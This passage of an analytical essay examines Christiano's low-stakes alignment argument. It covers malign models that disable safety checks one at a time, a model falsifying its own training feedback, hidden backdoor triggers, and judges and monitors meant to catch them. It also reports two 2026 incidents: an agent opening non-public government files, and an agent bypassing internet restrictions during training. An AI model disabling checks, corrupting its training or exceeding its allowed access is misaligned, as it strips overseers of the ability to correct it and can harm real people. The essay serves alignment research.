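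If the system wrongly switched off each of the ten checks with an independent probability of 1%, the probability of it switching off all ten would be one in 10²⁰. A malign hypothesis can switch off all ten. A commenter in the 2018 discussion made this general point about splitting a big task into small decisions. Voting among several copies, for instance, protects against scattered random errors, but not against many decisions going wrong together. The commenter considered the second kind of failure more likely, because the errors would come from the same faulty model.

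In theory, this case belongs to the high-stakes half, like the catastrophe with 100 preconditions, because almost all of the loss falls on the last decision.

The methods for that half may still miss it. An analyst who reads the record of one decision sees the system switch off one troublesome check for a plausible reason. The analyst has to know that the other nine checks are already off to recognise that switching off the tenth is a catastrophe. That is easy with ten checks in one office, but much harder with 1,000 small changes made over several years by different copies of the system.

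Slow feedback lets a malign hypothesis do more damage. Suppose the hypothesis starts with the same odds as before, 1,024 to 1, and the auditors' verdict on each change divides those odds by four. If the verdicts arrive at once, the hypothesis can switch off five checks before it loses control. If they arrive only after the tenth decision, its odds stay at 1,024 to 1 throughout, and it switches off all ten. The verdicts then reduce its odds to 1 to 1,024, but the account is already empty. A deviation budget therefore limits only what a hypothesis can do after feedback starts to arrive.

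Christiano's answer to dangers of this kind is a wide safety margin. He hoped researchers could find a model so conservative about anything that might do irreversible damage that it never fails irrecoverably. The margin must not make the model's ordinary task much harder, and engineers must be able to tell models that always keep to it from models that would sometimes cross it. For the payments company, a rule that the system may never switch off a check without the clerk's consent would be enough, and it would hardly interfere with the system's ordinary work.

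The commenter objected that such a margin is incompatible with using AI for a task as big as preventing nuclear war, where all of the AI's reasoning involves avoiding catastrophe. This is a good objection to any plan that relies on AI for such tasks. In a nuclear crisis even doing nothing may be catastrophic, so an AI adviser has no obviously safe option.

### What if a decision corrupts the training?

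The formal definition of low stakes has a gap that Christiano doesn't discuss in his 2021 post. Suppose the payments system approves a software update that makes the auditors' database record every objection as an approval. An aligned successor would notice the next morning and tell the engineers, who would repair the database for £20. Since `U[t]` assumes an aligned successor, the loss from approving the update is £20 under this definition.

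The real successor learns from the false records. If any decision can lose at most £20, a million decisions with accurate scores should lose about £20,000 in total, ignoring constants. If the records aren't corrected, those decisions could lose £20 million. The telescoping sum is still correct, because it counts these losses under the later decisions. But the argument that SGD will keep the later losses small fails, because SGD now receives the wrong scores. So the per-decision stake, ρ, can be tiny even when one decision does enormous damage.

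Christiano's proof avoids the problem by assuming that engineers can always compute `U[t]` exactly, whatever the AI did earlier. His informal description of low stakes explicitly rules the problem out by requiring that AI systems can't corrupt training quickly. The formal bound on ρ doesn't imply this condition, so anyone who relies on the bound has to check it separately.

He raised this danger in the 2018 discussion, where he said that the harder problem arises when a model meets a new situation and fails by deciding to dismantle the mechanism that was supposed to correct it. He hoped to train models to satisfy one fairly easy property on every input, namely that they never choose actions well designed to break the training process. The simplest repair to the formal definition is to treat any decision that could cut off or falsify later feedback as high-stakes, even if ρ is small.

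### Do both halves need the same judge?

The city with the water network needed a judge who could recognise harmful changes, and the payments company needs one who can recognise ruinous requests. This fits Christiano's hope that "knowing what the model knows" would serve both halves, since a treacherous model in some sense knows about the problem.

The notes *low vs high stakes alignment* give an example of how this might work. Imagine an AI with a hidden rule that makes it kill everyone if it is ever shown the solution to a certain very hard puzzle. Testers who can't solve the puzzle can't trigger the rule, just as they couldn't factor RSA-2048. But in a relaxed version of adversarial training, the adversary would only have to describe an input on which the AI would behave badly, not produce one. A judge who could see the rule could then penalise the AI for it. If even that game is too hard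 to win, the notes suggest a fast detector that watches for unusual behaviour while the AI is in use and may raise a few false alarms.

The judge needs somewhat different abilities for the two halves, though. Judging phone tariffs means ranking many acceptable answers, but an occasional wrong verdict does little harm. With payments, the judge only has to spot the ruinous ones, but must almost never miss one. A judge who errs 1% of the time may be good enough for tariffs, but if fraudsters send 100 ruinous payment requests, that judge has a 63% chance of letting at least one through.

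Christiano suggested a way to get the second kind of judge from the first. Engineers would repeatedly ask the judge, made up of many copies of a trained assistant working together, to find an input on which the model behaves badly, instead of asking it to approve each action. If the judge fails 10% of the time, 10% of the tests miss a flaw that is there, which is very different from the model failing on 10% of its inputs. If the failures were independent, six tests would all miss a flaw only once in a million.

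Another commenter pointed out that good average performance doesn't make the failures independent. The judge could do well on every model except the one engineers are about to release. Christiano replied that testing the current model would make up about half of the judge's work, so a judge that failed at it wouldn't have a good average. The commenter then noted that a regret bound might still allow 1,000 wrong answers in a row. Christiano said engineers could then run the test 1,001 times, which would probably still be a tiny part of the training.

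This would work if engineers knew the number was 1,000. But Christiano had said earlier in the exchange that they don't know the exact bound, so they wouldn't know how many tests to run. The judge also has to learn from its mistakes, and it receives no correction when it overlooks a flaw that nobody ever finds.

The hardest step may be explaining how an action would cause a catastrophe. An action that looks innocent may be dangerous only because of some complicated fact the AI has worked out about the world. Christiano hoped that if an AI has learned how to cause a catastrophe, explaining how the action would cause it need not be much harder. He acknowledged that this requires examining the AI's model of the world, and that critics doubt anyone can do it. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* lists both worst-case guarantees and extracting useful information from a system's thinking among the main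 open problems, and describes the plan as "not very close" to completion.

### Is the low-stakes half already solved?

The reviewer who considered the low-stakes problem solved concluded from this that outer alignment is mostly solved too. The reviewer saw growing evidence that the problem is easy, and found further support in a shift in accounts of AI risk, many of which now depend on a deceptive AI changing the world abruptly and irreversibly.

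This view has some merit. When people can see that an answer is bad, engineers already know how to collect corrections and retrain the model. They can now also examine a model without relying on its results, by training probes (small programs that read information from its internal activations) or by having a second model inspect its written reasoning.

Retraining also answers part of an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky. He expects gradient descent to produce systems that mostly do what training rewarded but have "weird squiggles", by which he means inputs that look ordinary but make the system misbehave. He added that a powerful system would produce unusual inputs for itself, because any plan that achieves a difficult goal is unusual. Christiano answered that engineers would train the system on those inputs as they came up, which is enough when the stakes are low.

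None of this addresses the water network, where every change looked like a success. A model's good answers to questions people can check provide little evidence about its answers to questions they can't. A second model that reads the first one's reasoning helps only if the reasoning reveals the harm and the second model reports it. The shift in risk scenarios is even weaker evidence, since it reflects what people worry about most, not whether anyone has solved the slower problem.

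In 2018, Christiano thought there was a better than one-in-three chance that alignment methods would keep working as AI systems grew, without needing ever more repair work. He understood Yudkowsky to give the opposite outcome more than 90%. Progress since then may justify a higher estimate than Christiano's, but the reviewer's claim that the low-stakes problem is "solved" is convincing only for decisions whose effects people can recognise before many more decisions follow.

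### Two incidents in 2026

Even ordinary mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August, according to SBS News (September 2026) and The Straits Times (October 2026), so at least six weeks passed before anyone at OpenAI could correct it.

The latency in Christiano's bound runs from a mistake to the first retraining that takes it into account. Retraining every night doesn't help if the company hasn't recorded the mistake as one. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day would make at least 44,000 between 18 June and the start of August. If each could affect 1/100,000 of the total value at stake, as in the earlier table, the agent could put 44% of that value at risk before correction began. Across a million decisions, even the tighter bound for convex losses would give no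 guarantee.

One case doesn't show how long mistakes usually take to discover, and OpenAI may catch most of them within hours. But the low-stakes argument only works if the delay is limited, and six weeks is a long time for a system that acts at machine speed. In 2018, the commenter who raised the 1,000 wrong answers worried that errors training hadn't brought out might appear after release, when human feedback would be much slower than the AI. Christiano agreed that they might, but he thought that if his general approach worked at all, there was a more than 50% chance that the human's part could shrink to small questions or disappear.

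The second incident happened on 20 September 2026, when an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed its internet restrictions, as Press Trust of India (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involves tools.

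Hardening a learner on invented cases assumes that its mistakes there do no harm. A mistake on an invented invoice can't empty a real account, but an agent that reaches the internet during training can affect real people and computers. Christiano's 2018 definition of a catastrophic failure covers any failure we could never recover from, "even if it occurs in the lab". OpenAI was able to stop the run, so the incident wasn't a catastrophe by that definition, but the company still had to pause much of its work. Training uses up a malign hypothesis's deviation budget harmlessly only if the agent can't affect anything outside the training environment.

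Neither incident is evidence of a malign hypothesis. An agent might cross a boundary because that helps with its assigned task, or because nobody trained it to recognise the boundary, and the dates and consequences would be the same as if a malign hypothesis were responsible. To tell the difference, investigators would have to find out why the agent acted as it did, and whether it had behaved better earlier to gain influence.
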